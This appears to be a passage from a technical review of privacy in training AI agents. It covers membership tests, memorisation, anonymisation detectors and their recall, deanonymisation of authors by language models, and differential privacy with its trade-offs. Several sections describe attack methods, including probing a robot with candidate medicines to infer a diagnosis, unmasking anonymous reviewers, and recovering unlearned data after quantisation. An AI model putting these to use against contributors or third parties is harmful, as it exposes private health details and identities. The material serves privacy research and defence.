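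Zhan and Moore (2025), in *Agentic Surgical AI*, trained a model to predict surgeons' next gestures, such as positioning a needle. For each surgeon who contributed data, they wrote a short text with an ID number and an average skill score, and gave the model an embedding of it. Including the skill score raised accuracy only from 83.3% to 83.9%, a small benefit for using a sensitive rating.

Zhan and Moore also report a perfect AUC of 1.00 for a membership test, but this is weak evidence of a leak through actions. The test examined the surgeons' embeddings, not the predicted gestures, and compared them with artificial embeddings rather than those of other real surgeons. A classifier can separate real from artificial embeddings without learning anything about a particular person. To show that gestures leak identity, an experiment would have to identify the right surgeon among several real ones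 from the predicted gestures.

### Agents trained on written descriptions

The literature on robots' privacy is still small. *SoK: Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (2026) reviews 96 papers and lists only five studies of privacy risks within the models themselves, including those by Peng et al., Christie et al. and Zhan et al. Another survey, *From bits to atoms* (2026), lists reconstructing whole recordings among the attacks robots are vulnerable to, but experiments with deployed behaviour mostly show either that an example was in the training data or that the behaviour nearly replays one.

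The action-error test measures how well the robots copy the movements they were trained to copy. The agent in the tile experiment plays for points, and the descriptions affect its moves only indirectly, so a test based on its moves is unlikely to come close to an AUC of 0.92. But the tile agent also trained many times on a small dataset, which is one of the conditions that made the robots leak.

A direct experiment would be fairly cheap, since the original descriptions cost under $2,000 and the network is small. Researchers could train 40 tile agents, giving each one the descriptions from a random half of the roughly 200 participants. About 20 agents would then have learned from any given participant's words, and about 20 would not have. The researchers could check whether the two groups play differently on the 25 boards that this person described. All the agents would need to train on the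 same boards, because otherwise the test might detect a familiar board instead of a familiar description. A clear difference would show only that the person took part. To find out whether a private detail can affect an agent's moves, the researchers would have to compare agents trained on two versions of the same description, one with the scar and one without.

Robots that follow instructions need a similar comparison. A contributor might label a demonstration "put Dad's insulin in the fridge", and the model would then train on that detail about the father's health along with the recording. Researchers could test whether the robot follows the recorded movement more closely when given those exact words than when given "put the box in the fridge". If so, someone who suspected that the father had diabetes could try different medicines in the instruction and see which one brought the robot's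 movement closest to the recording.

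## How much protection comes from collecting less text and anonymising it?

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only the personal data that the purpose requires. For example, a contributor who labels a demonstration "put the box in the fridge" teaches a robot much the same movement as one who writes "put Dad's insulin in the fridge", but reveals nothing about the father. Minimisation works regardless of the training method or the attacker's skill, because a model cannot leak a detail it never received. Anonymisation is harder because the developer already holds the detail and must find it before removing it.

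### Asking for less

The easiest change is to the instructions. Kumar and colleagues asked for enough detail to let someone else reproduce the board, which gave participants a reason to describe the pattern but not themselves. A developer could also ask contributors not to mention anyone. Banning all comparisons would be a mistake, because "like a staircase" may be the kind of abstraction that helps the agent. "Like my scar" gives a similar hint about the shape but also reveals something about the contributor's health.

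A project that tells annotators to avoid personal data should also check what they collect. For *MPR-GUI*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) collected phone screenshots in six languages to test how well models understand them. They told their annotators to avoid screens showing names, user IDs, email addresses or phone numbers, then reviewed every sample by hand. They conclude that the final dataset contains no personal identifiers, but they do not estimate how many the review might have missed.

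Quality rules can encourage people to write more. In the PrivacyAlign study, the form rejected any explanation shorter than 12 words, and longer answers leave more room for personal anecdotes. A checklist of reasons would have collected less text, but Tamber and colleagues needed the written reasons, which made the judging model more reliable. They did limit each annotator to one batch of six items, whereas participants in the tile experiment each wrote 25 descriptions.

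A developer could also collect descriptions only where they help most. For example, researchers could first train the tile agent without language, find the 100 boards where it plays worst, and collect descriptions only for those. At 9 to 12 descriptions per board, that would take 900 to 1,200 texts instead of 4,500 to 6,000. This is untested, and the agent might need descriptions of easy boards to learn the abstractions that help on hard ones.

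Collecting fewer descriptions of each board would leave the developer with less personal data, but it would be riskier for the remaining contributors because each would have more influence on the agent. The agent learns to guess the average embedding of a board's descriptions. When a board has ten descriptions, each supplies about a tenth of that average, but a single description would supply all of it.

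### Inventing the people and the accounts

An agent that handles email needs a mailbox to practise on, but the mailbox can be fictional. Tamber and colleagues started each scenario with a first name drawn at random from US baby-name records. Language models then invented a profile, a story, and the emails and calendar entries that an assistant would find. The sensitive details, such as a diagnosis, were mixed in with routine ones and didn't describe any real person.

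The models tended strongly to write about health, so the researchers capped each subject area at 25% of the scenarios and added a separate filter for healthcare. Without those corrections, an agent might have learned much more about protecting diagnoses than salaries. The invented scenarios protected the people described in the emails but not the 599 annotators who rated the replies, who were real people writing in their own words.

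Feizi, Nayak and colleagues took a similar approach to screen recordings in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025). Annotators from a data-labelling company made up everyday tasks in 87 open-source programs, carried them out, and labelled almost every visible button and menu in about 56,000 screenshots. Templates and a language model then turned the labels into instructions, so little of the annotators' own phrasing entered training. The researchers state that they collected no personally identifiable information.

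This restriction seems to have done little harm to performance. Models trained on 700,000 of these instructions were better at finding the right place to click than models trained on as many as 9 million examples from other sources. They were weaker on websites, because the training data came from desktop software. Invented tasks are also unusually well suited to teaching a model where to click, since finding a "Save" button does not depend much on whose document is open.

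Real data appears more valuable when an agent has to predict what people want. In *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of computer use by volunteers, mostly students, and trained models to predict when someone would turn to an AI assistant. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model was right 57.3% of the time before fine-tuning. Training on 741 real examples raised this to 74.0%, while training on the same number of examples written by a language model raised it to 62.1%, less than a third of the improvement from real data.

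One possible reason is that the volunteers used AI in bursts separated by long pauses, whereas a language model spread its requests more evenly when simulating their decisions. The researchers tried only one way of generating synthetic examples, so a better one might narrow the gap.

### Programs and synthetic text

Programs can replace descriptions entirely when a task can be expressed in code. In the tile experiment, programs with learned abstractions also made agents more human-like, and code that draws a U leaves no room for personal details such as a remark about surgery. It is much harder to write a program that captures what people mean by a polite reply.

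Synthetic text is safest when nothing private went into it, as in the PrivacyAlign scenarios. A company that wants text resembling its own customers' chats could fine-tune a generator on them or ask a language model to paraphrase each one, but text made either way can still leak private details from the chats.

A language model trained on private chats to generate synthetic ones can memorise the originals, as any language model can memorise its training data. When Barbero and colleagues had OLMo 2 generate a substitute for its own fine-tuning data, some of the output closely copied the originals. If the original data had been customer chats, the synthetic dataset would probably have included near copies of customers' messages.

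Paraphrasing can preserve a private fact. "A nurse asks how to tell her manager that she has lupus" may share no phrase with the original chat, but it keeps the job and the diagnosis. A search for names and numbers copied from the original would not detect this. The developer would have to compare the facts in the two texts as well as the wording.

### Separating worker IDs and deleting early

A developer can replace each worker ID with a random code and store the list linking codes to people separately. Using a new code for every text is safer, because someone who obtains the training file then can't tell which 25 descriptions one person wrote, except perhaps by their style. The developer can still use the list to find and delete a contributor's texts. This wouldn't affect the tile agent, which doesn't need to know who wrote a description.

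A personal assistant may need each person's records to stay linked. Tang and colleagues keep each volunteer's records together, and giving the models they tested a summary of the person's past behaviour raised average accuracy from 53.7% to 60.1%. But linked records also let anyone with the dataset combine small clues from up to a month of someone's computer use.

Keeping raw files for only a short time limits what a breach like the one at Mercor can expose, and prevents a company from using old recordings for a new model later. ProAgentBench's volunteers could withdraw at any time and have their data deleted within seven days, but deleting a screenshot does not change a model already trained on it. Early deletion also makes auditing harder, because many tests for memorisation compare the model's output with the original text.

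### Anonymisation, step by step

Suppose a contributor records a calendar task and types "Call Marta Lind on 555-0142 about Dad's insulin, he's the only vet on the island". Anonymising this sentence typically takes up to five steps.

1. Pattern matching searches for fixed formats, using rules called regular expressions. A rule for three digits, a hyphen and four digits finds the phone number. Names have no such format.
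2. A trained entity detector marks words as names, addresses and so on, based on the words around them. It has learned to do this from labelled examples and would probably find "Marta Lind".
3. Software replaces each item that it found. It can use a placeholder such as "[NAME]", an invented substitute such as "Ines Rowe", or a broader description such as "a friend". The last option is called generalisation.
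4. A language model rewrites the sentence to remove clues that the detector has no category for. The result might be "Call the clinic about a relative's prescription".
5. A person checks the result.

*SurrogateShield* (2026) explains that Presidio, the Microsoft tool that Hong and colleagues used to audit web data, combines the first two steps. The paper also warns that developers who use a cloud-based detector have to send it the private text before anything has been removed.

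OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which anyone can download and run on a laptop, sorts personal details into eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. None of these covers the father's use of insulin or his being the only vet on the island, although the second detail could identify him to anyone who lives there.

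The choice of replacement affects what an agent learns. A model trained on thousands of placeholders may start to write "[NAME]" in its own messages. Invented substitutes avoid this problem and also make any real name that the detector missed harder to spot among the invented ones. Generalisation and rewriting remove more clues to a person's identity, but they can also remove the details that the agent needs to learn a task. An agent cannot learn to copy a phone number into a calendar entry from an example that now reads "Call the clinic".

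### How much do detectors miss?

Recall is the share of real identifiers that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Recall matters more for privacy because each miss leaves a personal detail in the data. When precision is low, harmless words are deleted too, which damages the training text.

Several recent tests measured recall on very different material. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) used a sample system that turns résumés into profiles. *REDACT* (2026) is a multilingual benchmark that grades personal details by sensitivity. OpenAI's model card for Privacy Filter (2026) reports results on several synthetic datasets. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) compares a new detector with Privacy Filter and others on legal and medical text.

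| Detector | Test material | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | Résumé system | 88.9% | *Redacting Personal Data* |
| Presidio | Résumé system | 100% | *Redacting Personal Data* |
| Presidio | Highly sensitive details | 7% | *REDACT* |
| GPT-4.1 | Highly sensitive details | 74% | *REDACT* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Highly sensitive details | 77% | *REDACT* |
| Privacy Filter | General multilingual text | 98.0% | OpenAI |
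| Privacy Filter | Legal questions and medical consultations | 79.5% | OpenAI |
| Privacy Filter | Identifiers with no surrounding text | 58.4% | OpenAI |
| Privacy Filter | Legal and medical text | 64.0–67.1% | *GLiNER2-PII* |
| GLiNER2-PII | Legal and medical text | 72.2% and 68.1% | *GLiNER2-PII* |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because some tests count individual tokens and others may require the detector to mark exactly the right words. But differences in scoring can't fully explain why Presidio's results range from 7% to 100%. A résumé mostly presents names and phone numbers in standard forms, whereas the REDACT benchmark includes partial and disguised details. Presidio found only 2% of the partial details and 7% of the disguised ones.

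Privacy Filter relies heavily on context. It found 86.3% of identifiers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came first, 70.5% when the phrase came afterwards, and 58.4% when there was no phrase. It found only 21.4% of addresses that had no such phrase. This is a concern for screen recordings, where an address often sits alone in a box. The filter also worked better in English, where it found 95.6% of identifiers when the phrase came first, compared with between 71.5% and 82.1% in 11 other languages.

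Developers can improve these figures by labelling some of their own material and fine-tuning the detector on it. After OpenAI fine-tuned Privacy Filter on 10% of the training examples from the legal and medical dataset, recall rose from 79.5% to 96.0%. An untuned detector with high recall can also raise many false alarms. In the GLiNER2-PII comparison, only about a quarter of what Privacy Filter flagged matched a labelled identifier.

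Even a recall of 98% leaves many documents exposed. Suppose a detector finds each identifier with probability 0.98, independently of the others, and every document contains five. The chance that at least one remains in a document is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

In a collection of 10,000 documents, about 960 would keep at least one identifier at 98% recall, and about 6,800 would at 79.5%. The risk to each contributor also grows with the number of texts they wrote. Even at 98% recall, someone who wrote 25 texts with one identifier in each would have a 40% chance of at least one identifier remaining.

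Misses are not really independent, because a detector that fails to recognise an unusual surname may miss it every time it appears. In the extreme case, the detector would find either every identifier in a document or none. Then 200 of the 10,000 documents would keep all five identifiers and the rest would keep none. The total number missed would still be 1,000.

If human reviewers caught half of the identifiers that the detector missed, again independently, the share of affected documents would fall from 9.6% to about 4.9%. OpenAI recommends human review for sensitive material and describes Privacy Filter as "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee". Reviewers can also miss identifiers, though, and one who has never heard of the island would probably leave in the mention of the vet.

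### Identifying people after the names are gone

Text can identify someone through its content and style even if a detector has found every name and number. Language models have made identifying people this way much easier. The attackers in the following studies all had the text itself, so the results apply directly to anyone who obtains a training dataset. Someone with access only to the trained agent would first have to extract the text from it.

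Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, gave language models anonymised interview transcripts and asked them to name the interviewee. Without web search, open-weight models identified the right person in 15 to 28% of transcripts. When the researchers masked names and other entities in a sample of transcripts, at least one of the attacking models still succeeded on 85.3% of them. The rate for any single model may be lower, because a transcript counts as a success if any of the models succeeds.

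Telling the models to respect privacy made them less willing to name anyone, but some still found the right person in their search results for up to 62% of transcripts. A user who could read those results might identify the person without the model's help.

Anonymised text is also easier to attribute when the possible authors are known in advance. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), language models correctly identified the author of an anonymised scientific text from a group of experts in closely related fields 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers given the same task.

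In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name a text's author without giving them candidates, web access or samples of anyone's writing. Their main test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so no model could have memorised the answer. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, named the right reviewer 55% of the time.

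Authors are easier to identify from some texts than from others. In a separate set of recent public reviews, Fable identified 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not. The topic alone was a weak clue. Another Anthropic model named an author for 12% of 34 recent papers when it received only keywords and was asked who worked on the problem, and for 76% when it received the full text and was asked who wrote it.

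The danger is mainly to people who have already published a lot online. Fable named the author correctly in all five attempts for 93% of comments by the Reddit users it had the most information about, but for only 0.4% of comments by users it had no information about. It also did worse on short texts, naming the author for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. A crowdworker who writes one-line tile descriptions and rarely posts in public is therefore at little risk from this particular attack. A programmer who records coding demonstrations may be at greater risk, since Fable named the author for 79% of comments in a forum for C++ programmers.

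An attacker can also tell which answers to trust, because Fable was right 87% of the time when it reported a confidence of at least 25%. The average success rate therefore understates the risk to the people who are easiest to identify.

For less familiar writers, the attacker would need another source of information, such as a list of suspects with samples of their writing. An attacker who learns something sensitive about a known contributor does not need to identify anyone. Deleting names also does not remove hints such as the request for a low-sodium meal in the InferPriv study.

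### What rewriting achieves and what it costs

Rewriting is meant to remove these clues by changing the whole text. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) combined measurements of writing style with a language model's judgement to identify who wrote news articles. They then used the model's explanation of each identification to guide rewriting. They report that this made the writers harder to identify while preserving the meaning.

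Desai and colleagues found that rewriting a person's text with AI protected them only partly, because clues in the content remained. Rewriting can break up someone's long sentences, but an unusual combination of opinions remains unless the rewriter changes what the text says.

Text that a detector classed as AI-generated was much harder to attribute, with models naming the author of only 1 to 4% of such public reviews. Rewriting a person's own review may not give the same protection, because some of those reviewers may have let the AI supply the ideas as well as the words, leaving less in the text to identify them.

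Rewriting also takes far more computing than detection. In the résumé system, the fastest detector that found everything took about 13 milliseconds per text, while the language model's main task took about 9 seconds. If rewriting took as long as that task, processing 10,000 texts one at a time would take about 25 hours, while detection would take just over two minutes. A company could process many texts at once, so time is rarely the main obstacle.

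The greater drawback is that the agent learns from the rewriter's language instead of the contributor's. This matters if the aim is to teach an agent how people phrase requests. It may matter less for the tile agent, because a rewriter could remove the scar and keep the U shape. Researchers could test this with little effort by rewriting all the original descriptions and checking whether the trained agents still do better on the boards that people chose.

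### Two attempts to protect screen recordings

Two datasets of computer use show how researchers combine these methods. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 22,625 tasks that annotators recorded on personal computers. Each recording includes video, mouse and keyboard activity, and the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen that programs such as screen readers use.

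The first protection is a consent form that explains what the software records and forbids annotators to record private information. The data stays on annotators' computers until they upload it, and they can inspect all of it first. A member of the research team then reviews the task. Finally, GPT-4o reads a written record of each step and rates the task's privacy sensitivity as none, low, medium or high. The team rejects tasks that contain private information.

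The GPT-4o check sometimes gave a task the highest rating because a password box was visible, even though the annotator had left it empty. Human reviewers can correct errors like this, since they would normally rate such a task as harmless. But Wang and colleagues also say that reviewers might rate a task low or none if it mentions only an email address. An email address can identify its owner, and it is one of the details that researchers have extracted most often from language models.

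GPT-4o may also be unable to detect a message preview in the corner of the screen if the written record doesn't mention it. The check sends the record to OpenAI, so another company receives any private details before the team can reject the task.

ProAgentBench focuses more on the images. Its software takes a screenshot every second but filters out sensitive applications, such as banking. A vision-language model then examines the screenshots for names, faces, passwords and other details, and recommends whether to keep, blur or delete each screenshot. Volunteers review the images that the model would keep and make the final decision. A final rule-based check searches for leftover phone numbers, email addresses and suspicious window titles, and re-examines neighbouring screenshots if several from the same event have been deleted.

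The researchers permanently delete high-risk screenshots and replace each with a written description of the scene. They also delete the original text that software had extracted from the images. Only approved researchers can see the raw screenshots, and the public version contains de-identified ones.

The dataset carries privacy risks beyond the screenshots themselves. Some records keep a file's full path on the volunteer's computer, which often includes an account name that may reveal the person's real name. Some volunteers' folders may contain copies of screenshots left over from the privacy processing. The dataset also stores the text of conversations with AI assistants, where people may have described their own lives. But Tang and colleagues acknowledge that strict filtering may leave the dataset with few examples of sensitive work. An agent would then have less chance to learn how to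 help with it.

Neither team measured how much private information their methods missed. Wang and colleagues describe false alarms but don't report how often private information went undetected. Tang and colleagues report a 97.6% success rate for labelling events correctly, not for removing personal details.

Either team could estimate the missing figure by planting invented names and phone numbers in some recordings and counting how many remain after every layer. It could also have new reviewers search a random sample of the finished dataset, but the sample would need to be large. At one screenshot per second, 500 hours produces 1.8 million images. If reviewers checked 1,000 of them and found nothing private, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or some 5,400 images.

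## Can the training method limit what an agent learns from any one person?

No filter finds every personal detail, so some will usually reach training. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record in the training data can change the trained model. The developer doesn't have to know which records are sensitive, because the limit applies to all of them. It reduces the model's performance, and it protects people only if the developer chooses the right thing to count as a record.

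### The definition

Imagine training the tile agent many times with a certain description and many times without it. Training involves chance, so each run produces a slightly different agent. Under differential privacy, no outcome can be much more likely with the description than without it. In symbols, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

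for all datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for every set of possible outcomes O. Pr stands for probability. Either dataset can play the role of D, so the limit works in both directions. ε (epsilon), the privacy budget, sets the largest allowed ratio between the two probabilities, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. δ (delta) is a small extra allowance on top of that ratio.

Suppose an agent trained without a contributor's text would output their phone number in one run in a billion. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding the text can raise this to at most 2.7 runs in a billion. A δ of one in 100,000 would allow a far larger increase, so developers try to keep δ tiny. The limit holds however skilled an attacker is and whatever else they know, and nothing anyone does with the finished agent can weaken it unless they use the original data again.

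### How private training works

The standard method, DP-SGD, changes how a model learns from its gradients. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) describes one round of it in four steps.

1. Choose a random batch, giving each record the same small chance of being in it.
2. Compute the gradient for each record and clip it to a maximum length C. The formula is ḡ = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient g. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
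3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, so it is large enough to hide whether any single record was there.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the model.

Each round adds to the privacy loss, and software called an accountant calculates the total over all rounds. Developers usually choose the total ε first, then use the accountant to find the smallest σ that achieves it.

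Clipping mainly affects unusual records, because text that a model predicts badly tends to produce a large gradient. Feldman argues that a model has to memorise these same records to do well on rare cases, so some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid.

The noise doesn't grow with the size of the batch, so it matters less in larger batches. This favours companies with huge datasets over a study with 200 participants.

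### What the limit means for membership inference

The definition leads directly to a bound on membership tests. Let O be all the agents for which an attacker would answer "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of O is the attacker's true-positive rate, and if it wasn't, the probability of O is the false-positive rate. Therefore

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

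The table gives the highest true-positive rate this allows when δ is 0.

| ε | At a 1% false-positive rate | At a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 2.0% |
| 8 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Unlike a low AUC, this bound also covers people whose text is unusual. With δ = 0, a test that never wrongly flags anyone can't correctly flag anyone either, so the 100 unusual descriptions in the earlier example could not all have stood out.

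The last row matters because researchers who fine-tune language models with differential privacy often report results at ε = 8. Real attacks may succeed much less often than the bound allows, because the bound assumes an attacker who has the model's parameters and knows all the other records. But at ε = 8 the bound guarantees almost no protection, so any protection has to be measured.

### Protecting a person rather than a record

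Suppose each tile description has ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. If a participant wrote 25 of them, the limit applies once for each description removed, so that person's ε is 25 × 0.1 = 2.5. At a 1% false-positive rate, an attacker can detect a single description at most 1.1% of the time, but could detect the person's participation up to 12.2% of the time. A nonzero δ also grows, to at most k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ for k records, so a δ of 0.001% per description becomes at most about 0.28% for the person.

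People who contribute the most therefore get the weakest protection. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) addresses this problem by giving every user the same guarantee. One way to do this is to cap the number of records per person. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, points out that keeping more than one record per person is often worthwhile, because a larger and more varied dataset needs less noise for the same privacy. Multiplying ε by the cap usually overstates the privacy loss, and *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) shows how to calculate it more exactly for several common methods.

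Another way is to treat everything from one person as a single record. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) does this with the Enron emails, which it uses to decide how to combine public datasets. In each round, it averages the gradients from a sample of one user's emails. It then clips the average once and adds noise, so someone with thousands of emails has no more influence than someone with ten.

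Developers can also choose whether to draw random examples or random people for each batch. *Differential Privacy Regularization* (2024) describes a comparison of the two by Charles and colleagues. With the same amount of computing, drawing people tended to give stronger privacy and better models, especially when the privacy requirement was strict.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Google has pretrained a one-billion-parameter language model with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025), the model's technical report, reports a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences to dilute the noise that private training adds. The model answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for a similar model trained without privacy. Google describes its overall performance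 as comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

Google prompted VaultGemma with 50 tokens from each of roughly a million training samples and found no case where it reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced some of its training text.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on harder cases, using 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for a Llama model of about the same size. In one case, VaultGemma produced the second half of a cryptographic hash, which is practically impossible to guess. The researchers could not check whether the passages were in VaultGemma's training data, but the correct hash is hard to explain unless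 the model was trained on it.

This is consistent with Google's guarantee, which treats repeated sequences as separate records. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and copies on other websites would add to that. Seven copies at ε = 2 give a combined ε of 14, which hardly limits an attacker.

Developers can use less compute by starting from an ordinary pretrained model and applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning. This protects people whose text is used for fine-tuning, but not people in the pretraining data, whose details the model may already have memorised. A company could truthfully say that it fine-tuned its agent with differential privacy even if the agent still gave out email addresses from the web.

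Private training also makes models less accurate about facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles written after its pretraining data ended. They then had it write the articles from their titles and used another model to check each claim. On AI topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9%.

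In a smaller experiment, GPT-2 trained on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts at any frequency tested.

Private training protects a phone number that appears once well, but it is a serious problem for an agent that needs to learn uncommon facts from its contributors. The privately trained models also tended to make up an answer rather than leave it out, so this method could reduce leaks but produce more invented phone numbers, some of which would belong to real people.

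### Ratings

Ordinary private training works badly on ratings. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on pairs of replies, using a method that needs no reward model. On new pairs, the non-private version favoured the human-preferred reply 64% of the time. With DP-SGD at ε = 16, this fell to 55%, and training took six times as long.

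Jiang and colleagues got much better results by protecting only the rater's choice. If the prompt and replies are public, swapping which reply the rater preferred changes the gradient along just one direction, so the other directions don't need noise. Their method multiplies each example's loss by a random weight, which sometimes pushes the model the wrong way but is correct on average. At ε = 1, accuracy was 63.6%, compared with 64.8% for standard training.

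This suits raters who compare computer-written replies to public questions. It does not protect a user whose thumbs-up releases a private conversation for training, because the sensitive part is the text. The ε of 1 also covers only a single rating, so someone who gave 50 would have an ε of 50.

Protecting all of a person's ratings together is much harder. A traditional technique, randomised response, flips some ratings at random before training. If a person has m ratings and a total budget of ε, it keeps each true rating with probability

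e^(ε/m) / (1 + e^(ε/m))

For 50 ratings and ε = 3, this is 51.5%, barely better than replacing each rating with a coin toss.

In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) average the gradients from each person's ratings, leave out people whose averages are far from the rest, and add noise in proportion to how much the remaining averages can differ. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 simulated users and 50 ratings each. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those the model wrote before it learned from ratings. At ε = 3, where privacy is stronger, the new summaries won less than half the time, so the training had made the model worse. A two-billion-parameter model won 39% of comparisons at ε = 3 and 63% at ε = 8. The method needs less noise partly because it ignores outliers, so people with unusual preferences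 may have little say in how the agent behaves.

### Prompts used in reinforcement learning

Private training has worked better with automatically checked rewards. Zhao and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter model write eight answers to each mathematics problem and rewarded the correct ones. They combined the gradients from the eight answers into one and clipped that. If they had clipped each answer's gradient separately, each problem would have contributed eight clipped gradients, and hiding whether a problem was in the training data would have taken eight times as much noise.

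At ε = 8, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 51.6% on one set of problems and from 70.7% to 74.3% on another. These gains were 85% and 90% as large as those from non-private training. About half of the first gain came from writing answers in the expected format. A control model, trained with the same noise but no rewards, barely changed.

Zhao and colleagues also used the same budget to train the model privately to imitate worked solutions, but this produced no measurable improvement on either set. They suggest this is because a long solution spreads a limited gradient over many words, while the reward depends only on the final answer. On multiple-choice questions, where the text to imitate was only four tokens long, imitation worked as well as training with rewards. The model also had more to learn on those questions, and private reinforcement learning achieved only 45% of the non-private gain.

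ε = 8 is too large to give much of a guarantee, so the most encouraging result may be from an earlier run at ε = 1, which lowered accuracy on the first set by only about 0.6 percentage points. At that level, a membership test with a 1% false-positive rate could identify at most 2.7% of the problems. The researchers didn't run such a test on their private models. They did stress that they protect a prompt and not a person, so a user who supplied 100 prompts would have a far weaker guarantee.

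### Robots and other control policies

Private training for agents that act is at an earlier stage. *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2026) treats a whole sequence of actions as one record, which would correspond to one robot demonstration. *Preserving Expert-Level Privacy in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) protects each expert whose behaviour the agent learns from, which better suits contributors who record many demonstrations. Nobody seems to have published a vision-language-action model trained with differential privacy.

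Limiting what an agent learns from any one person could suit a robot that learns from thousands of homes, but not one that learns from a single household. If the robot has to behave almost as though its owner had never taught it anything, it can't learn how the owner likes dinner cooked. For personal robots, Christie and colleagues instead use a key to control who sees the learned behaviour, without limiting how much the robot learns.

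### Weaker measures

Developers can also reduce memorisation with methods that offer no formal guarantee. These methods need less compute and usually harm performance less, but someone has to test whether they worked.

Deduplication removes repeated text before training. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that language models generated a passage appearing ten times in their training data about 1,000 times as often as one appearing once. Removing copies also makes differential privacy more meaningful, since its limit on what a model learns from one example then covers the only copy. But software that looks for matching text won't detect five differently worded mentions of the same operation by one contributor.

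Making fewer passes over the training data also reduces leakage somewhat. Stopping early would have reduced the leaks that Dai and colleagues found in a language model and that Peng and colleagues found in OpenVLA, but both were already measurable within the first few passes.

Another approach is to leave some tokens out of the loss. The model still reads them, but training never rewards it for predicting them. Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the "goldfish loss". If training skips two digits of a phone number, someone who extracts the other eight has a one in 100 chance of guessing the rest. The method uses the text just before each token to decide whether to skip it, so that it skips the same digits each time and the model doesn't learn them on a later pass. If the number also appears in a different document, training may skip different digits there. Skipping tokens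 also protects a diagnosis less well, because the rest of the sentence may give it away.

Unlearning means removing a person's data after training. The sure way is to retrain the model without it, which would take little computation for the tile agent but an enormous amount for a large language model. Developers therefore usually adjust the existing model so that it is less likely to produce the unwanted text.

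Unlearning may hide the text without removing it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models retained on average 21% of the material they were supposed to forget, but 83% after the researchers rounded the parameters to four bits, a common way to make models smaller. The evidence on email addresses is more favourable, since the recovery method in *Sleeping Secrets* worked much less well after deliberate unlearning.

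Even completely removing one person's data can expose other people's details, as it did in the experiment by Borkar and colleagues. A developer who has published a model's parameters also can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

### When many people repeat the same fact

A more basic objection is that differential privacy protects records or contributors, while the person at risk may be someone many contributors write about. Suppose 40 people on an island each mention, in separate texts, that the local vet has diabetes. Together, the texts can teach the agent the diagnosis, even if no single text has much effect. If the guarantee for each text is ε = 0.1, the guarantee for all 40 is ε = 4, and the bound on an attacker's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate rises to about 55%. In *VaultGemma*, a post announcing the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge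 that the model can generally provide information that appears in many training sequences.

One reply is that the method is working as intended. An agent has to learn things that many people say, and it would have learned the vet's diagnosis even if any one of the 40 had stayed silent. That is a good answer to a contributor who worries about taking part, but it is less satisfying for the vet, who never took part and whose diagnosis could now reach people far beyond the island.

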